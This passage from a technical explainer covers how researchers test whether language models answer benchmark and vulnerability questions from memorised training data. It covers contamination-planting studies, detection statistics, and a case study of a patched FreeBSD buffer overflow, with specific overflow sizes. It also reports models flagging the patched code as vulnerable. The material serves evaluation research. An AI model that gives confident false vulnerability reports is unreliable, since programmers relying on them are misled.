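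The judge's instructions matter as well. Kaplan had two reviewers, one of them an AI assistant, label 60 replies without seeing the judge's labels. They agreed with the judge on 96% of the replies that took a clear position. But when the model had misunderstood the question, the judge still forced the reply into one of the available categories. A judge labelling replies to edited items therefore needs a category for unclear replies. Asking the judge which city a reply names is also safer than asking whether the reply is correct, because the judge then relies less on its own memory of Curie's birthplace.

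### Reading the three runs together

The table below combines the removal run with the two kinds of edit. It assumes that the model answered the unedited item correctly and had no search tools. If the model declined to answer in the removal run, the item counts as "wrong". Single items are noisy, so the tester should look at how many fall in each row. For example, the 18 items on which the model returned to the original answer belong in the four rows marked "Original", and their results in the other two runs determine which of those rows each item goes in.

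| Evidence removed | Answer-changing edit | Answer-preserving edit | Best-supported reading | What else could produce it | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | New | Right | The model uses the evidence | The evidence triggers recall, which the model abandons when the text contradicts it | Unedited control items |
| Wrong | New | Wrong | The model uses the evidence but handles the new wording badly | The rewrite changed the meaning | The same rewrite on control items |
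| Wrong | Original | Right | Something in the evidence triggers recall | The model takes the edit for a mistake | The same edit, with an instruction to use only the input |
| Wrong | Original | Wrong | The exact wording triggers recall | Familiar wording triggers a general habit, such as expecting a trick | The first 40% of the item, to see whether the model can complete it |
| Right | New | Right | The answer is overdetermined, and the model follows the evidence in a conflict | The model answers from memory unless the text contradicts it | Unedited control items |
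| Right | New | Wrong | The rewrite confused the model | The rewrite hid a name that the model needed for recall | The same rewrite with the original names restored |
| Right | Original | Right | The model answers from memory or a general prior | The model missed the edit or took it for a mistake | The same edit on control items |
| Right | Original | Wrong | Recall depends on names or phrases that the rewrite changed | The rewrite made the item harder | A rewrite of the cue alone, then of the evidence alone |
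| Either | Something else | Either | The edit made the item harder | The answer key or the judge is wrong | A placebo edit of the same size |

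## How well the test detects memorisation that is known to be there

Researchers use counterfactual ablation to infer memorisation from a model's answers. To check how often that inference is right, they need models whose training data they know, either because they chose it or because the developer published it.

### Counterfactual memorisation

The most direct way to measure memorisation is to train models with and without a document and compare them. Zhang and colleagues did this, measuring the share of the document's tokens that each model predicted correctly from the preceding ones. Their estimate of counterfactual memorisation is the difference between the two groups' averages. A recipe for pork and noodle soup scored 0.58. Two stock-market reports written from a template scored about 0.04, because the training data contained many near-copies, so a model could predict a report it had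 not been trained on from the others.

Each of 400 models was trained on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and absent from about 300, so the same 400 models provided a score for every document. But the models had only about 112 million parameters each, and nobody could afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times. Even with enough money, an outsider couldn't do it for a closed model without the developer's data and training code.

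Counterfactual memorisation is also narrower than recall. Curie's birthplace is on thousands of web pages, so leaving one biography out of the training data would hardly affect a model's answer. That biography would have a score near zero, even though the model could still answer "Warsaw" from memory. For a widely copied test item, the comparison is useful only if the models trained without the item have seen none of its copies either.

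### Learning puzzles by heart and learning to solve them

*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) controlled the training data by fine-tuning models on "knights and knaves" puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Zoe says, "Oliver is a knave," and Oliver says, "Zoe is a knave and I am a knave." A knight could not call himself a knave, so Oliver is a knave. Zoe's statement is therefore true, and she is a knight. Changing "and" to "or" in Oliver's statement reverses the answer.

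Xie and colleagues wrote a program that makes such edits and calculates the new answer. They combined the results before and after an edit in a score called LiMem (Local Inconsistency-based Memorization):

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the edit. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the edit, its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 0.6 and its LiMem is 0.36.

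Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini were fine-tuned, usually on 1,000 puzzles that all had the same number of people. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles. LiMem on the training set reached about 0.5 for the hardest puzzles, which had eight people.

That doesn't mean the models had memorised half the puzzles, because LiMem counts every failure after an edit, whether or not the model returns to the original answer. A model that solves 70% of unfamiliar puzzles, with independent chances of success before and after the edit, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorised anything. LiMem was generally higher on the training puzzles than on new ones, which is better evidence of memorisation.

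Changing a statement in a puzzle so that its answer changed produced higher scores than rewording the puzzle or renaming the people. The highest scores came from redefining knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, after which the models got almost every answer wrong. Llama3-8B's LiMem was about 0.8 in this case. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models expected knights to be honest, which would be a general prior rather than recall of a particular puzzle.

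The models also learned to solve puzzles they had not seen. Training on puzzles with a given number of people usually improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers of people. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer misidentified at least one person, so memorised answers cannot explain its gains. GPT-4o-mini improved when no more than half of the training answers were wrong, but not when all of them were.

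As training continued, LiMem rose even though the model failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were edited. This can happen because LiMem also depends on accuracy. A model that solves 40% of the puzzles and fails three quarters of those after the edit scores 0.30. If it later solves all of them and fails half after the edit, it scores 0.50, although it has become more consistent. A tester who finds that a model has memorised a benchmark therefore can't conclude that it lacks the skill the benchmark measures.

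### Planting test items in the training data

The most direct way to check counterfactual ablation is to train a model on benchmark items and see whether the test detects them. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* with models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B on the benchmark MMStar for one, two or three passes (epochs), using standard fine-tuning or LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

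Park and colleagues then edited the images so that a different option became correct. In an example from another benchmark, an image generator changed the speed limit on a road sign. People checked the results and kept about a third of the MMStar items. The table shows LLaVA's accuracy on these items, along with its results on two other tests they tried. One removes the image, and the other rotates the answer options and counts an item as correct only if the model answers correctly in every order.

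| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Original | Image edited to change the answer | Image removed | Options rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | 19.4% | 26.1% |
| LoRA, 1 epoch | 52.5% | 44.2% | 26.7% | 29.1% |
| LoRA, 3 epochs | 54.3% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 55.6% |
| Standard, 1 epoch | 41.8% | 33.3% | 19.8% | 25.9% |
| Standard, 3 epochs | 50.7% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 22.0% |

The answer-changing edit detected contamination best. All 12 contaminated versions of the two models did worse on the edited images, by 7 to 43 percentage points, while both clean models did better. The removal run did not detect contamination in the LLaVA model with three epochs of standard fine-tuning, whose accuracy without images was lower than the clean model's. Rotating the options, which preserves the answer, was misleading because the clean model lost almost 12 points, while the model with three epochs of LoRA lost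 none.

In another answer-preserving edit, Park and colleagues replaced the wrong options with correct answers to unrelated questions, which made the right option easier to pick out. Only 4 of the 12 contaminated models did worse on this version. This fits Singh's finding that paraphrasing removed almost none of the advantage models gained from having seen the answers.

The answer-changing test also worked when the training data contained paraphrased questions, although one LLaVA model's accuracy fell by only about a point. When the test used pairs of real photographs instead of generated images, the contaminated models' accuracy fell by 20 to 46 points and the clean model's rose by 0.3 points.

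These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than most real ones. The edited images were often clearer than the originals, which is why the clean LLaVA model gained more than 31 points. If the edits made the items harder, a clean model could lose accuracy too, and Park and colleagues would wrongly flag it because their rule flags any drop. They also tested very few clean models, so the false-alarm rate remains uncertain.

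In the hardest case, the leaked items were mixed with 665,000 other training examples. After one pass through this mixture, LLaVA scored 51.8% on the original items of another benchmark, RealWorldQA, and 50.0% on the edited ones. Park and colleagues count this as a detection, but the difference is only 8 of 440 images and could easily be chance. The clean model scored 52.1% on the original items, so the leak had not raised the score, and there may have been little memorisation to detect.

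### How much exposure is enough

*Hubble* (2025) planted test items during pre-training instead of fine-tuning. It trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, and randomly assigned each item to appear between 0 and 256 times. The project took 200,000 GPU hours.

One of the planted benchmarks was WinoGrande, whose items often come in pairs that are almost identical but have opposite answers. The models did worse on the partners of planted items than on unseen items. An answer-changing edit should cause this drop when a model has memorised the original, because recalling the planted item gives the wrong answer to its partner. The models also did worse on planted items presented in a new format than on unseen items.

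Some planted items left little trace. *Hubble* used the models' token probabilities to tell planted items from unseen ones. For questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, the best method reached an AUC of only 0.58 for single copies, 0.73 for four copies and 0.94 for 16. On three other benchmarks, however, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy. When the items appeared only in the first quarter of training, the models no longer showed any memory of them at the end. If a tester finds no recall in such a model, the result is correct, even though the training data was contaminated.

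Equal exposure can also raise accuracy by very different amounts. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), the same intensive contamination added between 1.9 and 78.7 points, depending on the model and benchmark.

Tests that use a model's probabilities instead of its answers have had mixed results. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a method that compares the probability a model assigns to a text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly altered versions. On models fine-tuned on benchmark items, the method's average AUC was about 51%, or roughly chance. After further reinforcement learning, it was between 47% and 50%. Another method, which compared the model with a reference model, still had an AUC of 88% after some of this extra training.

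Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three other probability-based methods on 25 models and got the right outcome in 201 of 335 cases. One of the methods needs unseen text that closely matches the suspect text, and it raised false alarms when the two texts differed in ways unrelated to memorisation.

### How many items a test needs

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a formula for the approximate number of items needed to detect a leak 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

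number of items ≈ ( 2.49 / (α × e) )²

Here α is the share of items the model saw in training, and e measures how well the test separates seen from unseen items. To get e, the tester subtracts the average score on unseen items from the average on seen items, then divides by the standard deviation of the scores on unseen items.

Suppose a model returns to the original answer on 40% of the items it has seen and 10% of those it hasn't. The standard deviation for the unseen items is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so e is (0.4 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 1. The tester would need about 25 items if half the benchmark leaked and about 620 if a tenth did. Many benchmarks have fewer than 620 items. The formula also assumes a large set of control items.

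Shihab and colleagues found the formula unreliable for small tests, so the figure of 25 is only a rough guide. They got better results by simulating the planned test on items whose status they already knew.

They also planted 200 reading-comprehension questions in a small model's training data, four times each. Exact copies left the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases and then copies with the words shuffled. The apparent signal from planting only the answers was drift, which also occurred in a model trained for the same time without the planted material.

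### Comparison with text the model cannot have seen

Models can sometimes complete a text word for word without having seen it before, so a verbatim completion does not prove memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a published method of searching for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. The method got Llama 2 to produce both a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

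Cooper and colleagues therefore compare each suspect text with similar texts from after the cut-off. They score all of them in the same way, for example by the probability that the model produces the exact continuation, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of control texts that score at least as high) / (number of control texts + 1)

If a suspect text scores higher than all 99 control texts, p is 1/100. The model would produce a result this extreme at most 1% of the time if the suspect text were another unseen text of the same kind.

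They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from after the cut-off. Given the start of a passage, the model correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, so predictability would account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. For the next 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, so correct longer continuations are rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

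The completion test on unfinished mathematics problems has the same weakness. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran it on seven models with 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026, most of which the models could not have seen. Given the first 40% or 60% of a problem, no model reproduced the rest word for word. Given 80%, the models did so in 8.6% of attempts, partly because these problems often end with a stock request such as "Find m+n".

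Anand's remedy is to give the same problem to models from other families. If they can complete it too, it is probably predictable. Counting near matches as completions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 22.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Removing the problems that models from other families also completed, or nearly completed, left 11.4%. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, the same step lowered the figure from 8.0% to 1.6%.

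The completion test can also miss memorised content. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a further-trained version of it, completed only 2.6%. The extra training may have erased the memory, or it may only have stopped the model from reciting the problems while leaving it better at answering them. Anand's results fit the second explanation but do not prove it.

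Cooper and colleagues show that a model can memorise a lot of text that it almost never produces. They compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in Llama 3.1 70B's training data, with a later book by the same author. For 68.5% of the older book, the model gave the exact text a higher probability than any passage of original prose in the later one. But some of these probabilities were as low as about 10⁻²¹, and only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A tester who samples a few answers would miss most of this memorised text. The text could still affect a choice between two answer options, where a small difference in probability may be enough to change the result.

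Control texts must not contain passages from the model's training data. The control for *The Hunger Games* was its 2025 prequel, which quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so Cooper and colleagues removed such quotations before setting the threshold.

Tiwari and colleagues propose a ratio that compares a continuation's probability after its own opening with its probability after other openings, so it needs no unseen texts. To validate it, they retrained a small GPT-2 model 50 times, leaving out a different passage each time, and found a correlation of 0.71 between the ratio and counterfactual memorisation. They also found that about 40% of the sequences in a well-known data-extraction challenge were common enough to fail their test, although each had appeared only once in the training data, because a sequence that is unique as a whole can still have a predictable ending.

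### Behaviour recalled in different words

Matching text can also miss memorised content because a model may reproduce what a piece of code does without copying how it is written. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, call this functional memorisation. They count a function as memorised in this way if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's version behaves like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
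2. Its text is not a close match.
3. A similar model that has not trained on the function fails to reproduce its behaviour.

Meeus and colleagues chose functions with specific logic, such as hard-coded business rules, to avoid routine code that anyone might write. They gave four open models the first line of each function and some of the code before it. An AI coding agent then ran the original and the models' versions on about ten inputs and compared everything they returned or changed. In one case, a model's version had a text similarity score of only 0.26 out of 1 but behaved the same as the original on 80% of the inputs, while the comparison model's version matched on none.

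Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and dataset. Text matching missed more than 90% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Low text overlap in a removal run is therefore weak evidence that a model wrote the code from scratch.

The comparison models were mostly earlier versions of the same models, saved before they trained on the code in question. The later versions had also trained on much other material, so some of the difference may come from better programming skills. Choosing functions with arbitrary rules reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

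Running the code took two to five minutes per function. A faster alternative was to have a language model judge whether two versions did the same thing. The model found 68% of the matches and wrongly accepted 1% of the non-matches.

### A direction inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for signs of recall without editing the input. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, collected questions that mainly need reasoning, such as arithmetic, and questions that mainly need memory, such as the capital of a country. They recorded the activations at the last token of each question, just before the model starts to answer, and subtracted one average from the other:

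r = average activation for reasoning questions − average activation for memory questions

The result is a direction in the model's activation space. It separated the two kinds of question across subjects, in both English and Chinese, in all four open models tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along the direction also correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's rating of how much reasoning the question needed.

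Hong and colleagues tested whether the direction affects answers by adding a multiple of r to the model's activations as it ran. Moving Llama3-8B towards reasoning raised its score on a set of reasoning questions from 24.2% to 33.5%, and on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K from 49.0% to 53.1%. Moving it the other way raised its score on a set of factual questions from 33.4% to 35.6%. The gains for other models were often smaller, and in two cases there was no gain.

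Hong and colleagues then compared GSM8K with GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers and other details in GSM8K problems. Moving the models away from reasoning lowered accuracy more on the changed problems than on the originals. A slight shift even improved accuracy on the originals. They suggest that the models had been trained on GSM8K and were partly answering it from memory.

Unlike an outside test, examining activations can show what happens on the original item, without the conflict that an answer-changing edit creates. A tester could compare suspect items with control items along the same direction, without editing either.

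But Hong and colleagues built the direction from kinds of question, not from items they knew the models had memorised. The direction may partly reflect the difference between calculating and stating a fact, and the changed mathematics problems may be harder than the originals. Hong and colleagues also leave open whether a model's failure after an edit has the same internal cause as counterfactual memorisation. Measuring the direction on planted and unseen items in the *Hubble* models would be a stronger test.

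Xie and colleagues took three-person puzzles that Llama3-8B had trained on and could solve, and used the model's activations to predict which ones it would fail after an edit. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for one that used only the text of the puzzles and the model's responses. The activations therefore contained some information about which puzzles the model would still solve after an edit, but not enough to replace testing it on the edited puzzles.

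## Testing whether a reported software vulnerability comes from the code

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. A CVE number, such as CVE-2026-4747, identifies one vulnerability in a public catalogue. A patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw.

When a model reports a vulnerability, the evidence is the code, and the cue includes the project name, the function names and the wording of the request. A tester can check whether the model read the code or repeated an old advisory (a public notice about a flaw) by applying the patch for that flaw. The patch is a ready-made answer-changing edit. It is often only a few lines long, and it changes the correct answer from "vulnerable" to "safe", at least for that flaw.

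### A flaw in FreeBSD

On 26 March 2026, the open-source operating system project FreeBSD published an advisory about CVE-2026-4747 that credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" (FreeBSD, 2026). Carlini later confirmed the model was Claude Mythos Preview, according to flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026).

The flaw is in `svc_rpc_gss_validate`, a function that checks a signature in messages to a file server. As Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, explain, the function copies part of each message into a buffer, a fixed area of memory, of 128 bytes. Header fields take up the first 32 bytes, which leaves 96. The sender chooses the length of the copied part, and the only limit on it is 400 bytes. The copy can therefore run past the end of the buffer by up to 304 bytes:

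400 − (128 − 32) = 304

The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker take control of the machine. Johnston (2026) fixed this in *rpcsec_gss* with a check that rejects any length above 96 before the copy starts. The patch adds nine lines to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and removes one.

Carlini and colleagues tested Mythos Preview on unknown flaws because, with known ones, it is hard to tell a new ability from a remembered solution. When they gave the model some old Linux flaws to work on, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. Nobody can have published an advisory about an unknown flaw, so they conclude that a model's discovery of one "must be genuine".

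Their set-up also ruled out web searches, because Mythos Preview worked in an isolated environment that contained the source code but had no internet connection. They essentially prompted the model to find a vulnerability in the program, and each copy focused on a different file. The model found the FreeBSD flaw after several hours and hundreds of files.

### The same mistake in 2007

Rival Security, a company that sells AI agents for managing vulnerabilities, pointed out that in 2007 MIT had patched nearly identical code in its version of Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network. MIT's advisory (2007) describes the flaw, CVE-2007-3999, in terms that would fit FreeBSD's code almost word for word.

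| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | CVE-2007-3999 | CVE-2026-4747 |
| Function | `svcauth_gss_validate` | `svc_rpc_gss_validate` |
| Buffer | `rpchdr`, 128 bytes | `rpchdr`, 128 bytes |
| Limit on the length | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Fix | Check the length before copying | Check the length before copying |

According to flyingpenguin, the two versions are similar because both descend from the same University of Michigan code, and FreeBSD imported its copy in 2008, the year after MIT's fix. MIT's advisory had been public for more than 18 years when Mythos Preview examined FreeBSD, so it could well have been in the model's training data.

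### Recalling a report or recognising a pattern

Mythos Preview could not have recalled a report of CVE-2026-4747 if none existed. But it could have recalled the 2007 advisory, matched it to FreeBSD's similar function and checked whether that function had the same fix. It could also have recognised the well-known mistake of copying data into a fixed buffer without checking its length, which a model could detect without ever having seen Kerberos.

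Either kind of knowledge only suggests what to look for. The model still has to read FreeBSD's code to discover that the check is missing. Human researchers also look for old mistakes in related programs, and the vulnerabilities they find are just as real. Anthropic's argument that the model didn't recall a report is therefore sound, but it doesn't rule out help from memorised content about closely related code. Carlini and colleagues themselves partly credit the success of language models to their "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

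A tester could edit FreeBSD's function to see how much a model relies on resemblance. One good edit would be to add the same incomplete check as MIT's first patch, which still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes and which MIT replaced the next day. The header fields take up 32 bytes, so the patch probably compared the length with the whole buffer instead of the space left in it. Another edit could make the original code safe without any check by enlarging the buffer to 432 bytes (32 + 400).

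| Version of the function | Largest overflow | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with no check | 304 bytes | Vulnerable |
| Rejects lengths above 128 | 32 bytes | Vulnerable |
| Rejects lengths above 96 (the real patch) | 0 | Safe |
| No check, but a 432-byte buffer | 0 | Safe |

A model that only looks for a length check would get the second and fourth versions wrong, while a model that compares the sizes would get all four right. The prompt has to state the 400-byte limit, because another part of the program enforces it.

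Renaming the function and its variables would test whether the 2007 advisory specifically helped the model. If renaming makes a model miss this flaw more often, but has little effect on how often it misses similar flaws with no well-known precedent, the advisory probably helped.

### AISLE's test of the patched function

The most useful published test of this flaw is in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* by Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, a company that finds and fixes vulnerabilities with AI. Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models the vulnerable function without the rest of the code. He also told them that the function handles credentials from the network and that the credentials' length comes from the incoming message. All eight found the overflow.

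A reader, Chase Brower, then gave the patched function to one of the models, GPT-OSS-20b, which still reported a vulnerability. Fort followed up by running the patched and unpatched versions three times each on six models.

| Model | Correct on the vulnerable function | Correct on the patched function |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
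| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

The flip rate is 33% and the persistence rate is 67%. The last three models gave the same verdicts as a program that prints "vulnerable" whatever its input. Their explanations in the first test show that they had read the code, since all three worked out roughly how much space was left in the buffer. But a tester needed the patched version to learn that their verdicts did not depend on whether the copy was safe.

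Four of the six models gave the same answer in all three runs on the patched version, so the 18 runs on that version are closer to six independent observations. All 36 runs also concern one function, so the results are too limited to estimate how often these models raise false alarms on other code.

False alarms matter because most code is safe. Suppose a project has 1,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable, and a model flags all 10 along with two thirds of the safe ones. Only 1.5% of its 670 reports will be correct.

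### Why the models kept reporting a flaw

Recall is the least likely explanation for the false alarms. All six models came out before FreeBSD's advisory, so they cannot have memorised it. They may have memorised MIT's advisory, but it does not contain their most common argument, that the length could be negative and so pass the new check. That argument is about the patch, so the models had evidently taken the patch into account and still classified the code as vulnerable.

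The argument is also wrong. FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned number, which cannot be negative. A model given only the function might not have this information, because the declaration is in another file. But even if the length were negative, C would convert it to a very large positive number for this comparison, and the check would reject it.

Fort thinks the prompt probably encouraged the models to some degree to report a vulnerability. A person who sends one isolated function and asks for a security assessment usually has a reason to suspect it, so "vulnerable" is a sensible guess before reading any code. But GPT-OSS-120b received the same prompt and accepted the patch every time.

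Weak analysis must also have contributed, because the models got the rules of C wrong. Fort saw a similar weakness when models analysed a short Java program from OWASP, a source of security exercises. The program makes a list of three items: "safe", the user's input and "moresafe". It removes the first item, then reads the item at position 1. Java counts from 0, so position 1 now holds "moresafe", and the user's input never reaches the database. Many models called the program vulnerable, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrongly stated that position 1 held the user's input.

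Fort considers this exercise almost certain to be in the training data of large models, but they still got it wrong. The program looks like a classic database attack, and many models seem to have answered from their general knowledge of such attacks. Changing the position from 1 to 0 would make the program truly vulnerable, so a tester could build a pair of programs that differ by one digit.

GPT-OSS-20b was right about the Java program and wrong about the patched FreeBSD function, while the reverse was true for GPT-OSS-120b. Neither model calls everything vulnerable. The most likely explanation for the FreeBSD result is that the prompt made the models search for a flaw, and their analysis was too weak to show that their argument failed.

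Two more runs would help separate these causes. The first would use the patched function with a prompt saying that most of the functions under review are safe. If the false alarms mostly disappear, the original wording caused most of them. The second would use the original prompt with unrelated safe functions. If the models report flaws in those just as often, the problem has little to do with this function or its history.

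### Taking away the hints

Fort's prompt gave away part of the answer by saying that the length came from the incoming message. Giving the model only one function was a larger hint, because it told the model where to look. A hint is part of the cue, and a tester can remove it like any other input:

hint effect = P(correct | code, hint) − P(correct | code, no hint)

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models with a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight attempts with the whole file and eight with only the vulnerable function.

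| Model | Whole file: right function as main finding | Single function: flaw identified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | Unclear |

Semgrep gives three different counts of DeepSeek R1's correct answers with the single function (0, 3 and 4). For the other four models, narrowing the input from the whole file to one function raised the total correct from 2 of 32 to 31 of 32. Opus 4.6 scored zero on the whole file, although in seven attempts it reached the right function after first reporting something else.

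The two columns measure different things, because a model has to locate the right function in a long file but not in a prompt that contains only one. Even the plain prompt, "find the vulnerability in this file", implies that there is one. Semgrep tested only vulnerable code, so its figures do not show whether these models would have judged the patched code safe.

No attempt earned Semgrep's top score, which required the model to mention the 400-byte limit or the 304-byte overflow. The function does not contain that limit, so a model that saw only the function would have needed to know it already. A scoring rule like this, meant to reward analysis, can reward memory instead. In Fort's test, Kimi K2 gave the 400-byte figure. Unless the prompt supplied it, the figure came from the model's weights, but the model need not have learned it from either advisory, because it is a standard constant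 that appears in many programs.

The hint may not explain all of the difference between Fort's and Semgrep's results, because they mostly used different models and scored the answers differently. DeepSeek R1, which both tested, found the flaw in all three of Fort's runs and in at most four of Semgrep's eight. This is consistent with a large hint effect, but three of Semgrep's runs returned no answer.

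Semgrep's second test used a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD, another operating system. The flaw depends on numbers wrapping round when they get too large, and Fort's prompts had often included hints such as "consider wraparound behavior". With Semgrep's plain prompt and the single function, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in all eight attempts. DeepSeek R1 described parts of it correctly but classified the code as safe. One such answer got full marks because it contained all the expected keywords, so a tester should score the verdict separately from the description.

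Both companies sell security tools, and each drew a conclusion that suits its business. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. Semgrep recommends using conventional analysis to choose suspicious code before a language model examines it. AISLE published its full transcripts and Semgrep published its benchmark, so outsiders can check the results.

### Correct verdicts with the wrong explanation

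A model can also be right that code is vulnerable but wrong about why. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed the wrong line. It described the line with the real flaw as "good practice". A programmer who trusted the report would probably have left the flaw in place.

Lu and colleagues tested ten models on the vulnerable and patched versions of code from 114 CVEs. The models, all released by mid-2025, were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The prompt included related code, such as functions that call the suspect one. GPT-5 judged whether each model's explanation matched the known cause, and it agreed with human experts about 95% of the time.

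The models' verdicts were correct in 2,394 of 4,560 attempts (52.5%), where random guessing would get 50%. The explanation was wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. Even Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

The 30% is a share of all pairs, including those where the model misunderstood the vulnerable version, so it doesn't show, as Lu and colleagues conclude, that a model that correctly identifies a flaw fails to understand the patch more than 70% of the time. If a model is right about the vulnerable version in 40% of pairs and about both versions in 28%, it understands the patch in 70% of the pairs where it identified the flaw. A tester should report both the success rate over all pairs and the rate over pairs where the model identified the flaw.

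Half of the prompts also named the type of weakness to look for. This hint raised the share of correct verdicts only slightly, from 51.4% to 53.6%, but among correct verdicts it lowered the share with a wrong explanation from 34.6% to 26.1%. Some of that drop is expected, because the hint supplies part of the explanation.

Lu and colleagues also tried answer-preserving edits on 100 small programs from Juliet, a public collection of test cases for security tools. They renamed variables, added code that never runs and made other changes that left the flaw in place. The models' average score for correct reasoning fell from 53 to 27 out of 100 without the hint, and from 62 to 48 with it.

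The Juliet programs have been public for years, so the models may have memorised them, and part of the drop could come from edits that disrupted recall. The extra code may also have given the models more chances to make mistakes, which would explain why naming the weakness helped. Separating the two effects would require making the same edits to newly written programs.

### Patched code and unrelated code

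The choice of safe examples can make a model look much better at finding flaws than it is. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, built TrapEval to measure this. They combined vulnerable C and C++ functions with two kinds of safe code: patched versions of the same functions, and unrelated functions from the same kinds of project. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on each combination.

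Qwen3-8B reached 81% accuracy when it was trained and tested with unrelated safe code, but the same model flagged 94.38% of patched functions as vulnerable. The table shows how often versions of Qwen3-8B flagged vulnerable functions and their patched counterparts.

| Safe code used in training | Trained to explain its answer | Flags vulnerable code | Flags patched code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
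| No fine-tuning | – | 28.18% | 24.81% | 3.37 points |
| Unrelated functions | No | 97.46% | 94.38% | 3.08 points |
| Unrelated functions | Yes | 63.42% | 59.70% | 3.72 points |
| Patched versions | No | 72.41% | 62.48% | 9.93 points |
| Patched versions | Yes | 49.30% | 42.95% | 6.35 points |

The difference between how often the model labels flawed code vulnerable and how often it labels the patched version vulnerable is the best measure of whether its verdict depends on the flaw. Training on unrelated code made the model far more likely to label code vulnerable but no better at detecting a patch. It had apparently learned which kinds of function tend to have flaws. Training it to explain its answers reduced false alarms but made it miss more real flaws. Only training on patched versions increased the difference, and even then the model gave both versions the same verdict in most pairs.

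After training on pairs, the five models had between 52% and 58% accuracy on the pairs. The published rates imply that about 57% of the test functions were vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have done about as well as the best of the five.

The models could fail this way without recalling particular CVEs. Huang and colleagues kept both halves of each pair out of the fine-tuning data, and a general prior about risky-looking code would produce the same pattern. Wrong labels could also explain some failures. Huang and colleagues cite evidence only that more than half the labels in each of their source datasets are correct, so even a perfect model might score well below 100%. The models also saw each function alone, although its safety can depend on checks elsewhere in the program.

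### Testing for recall of a particular CVE

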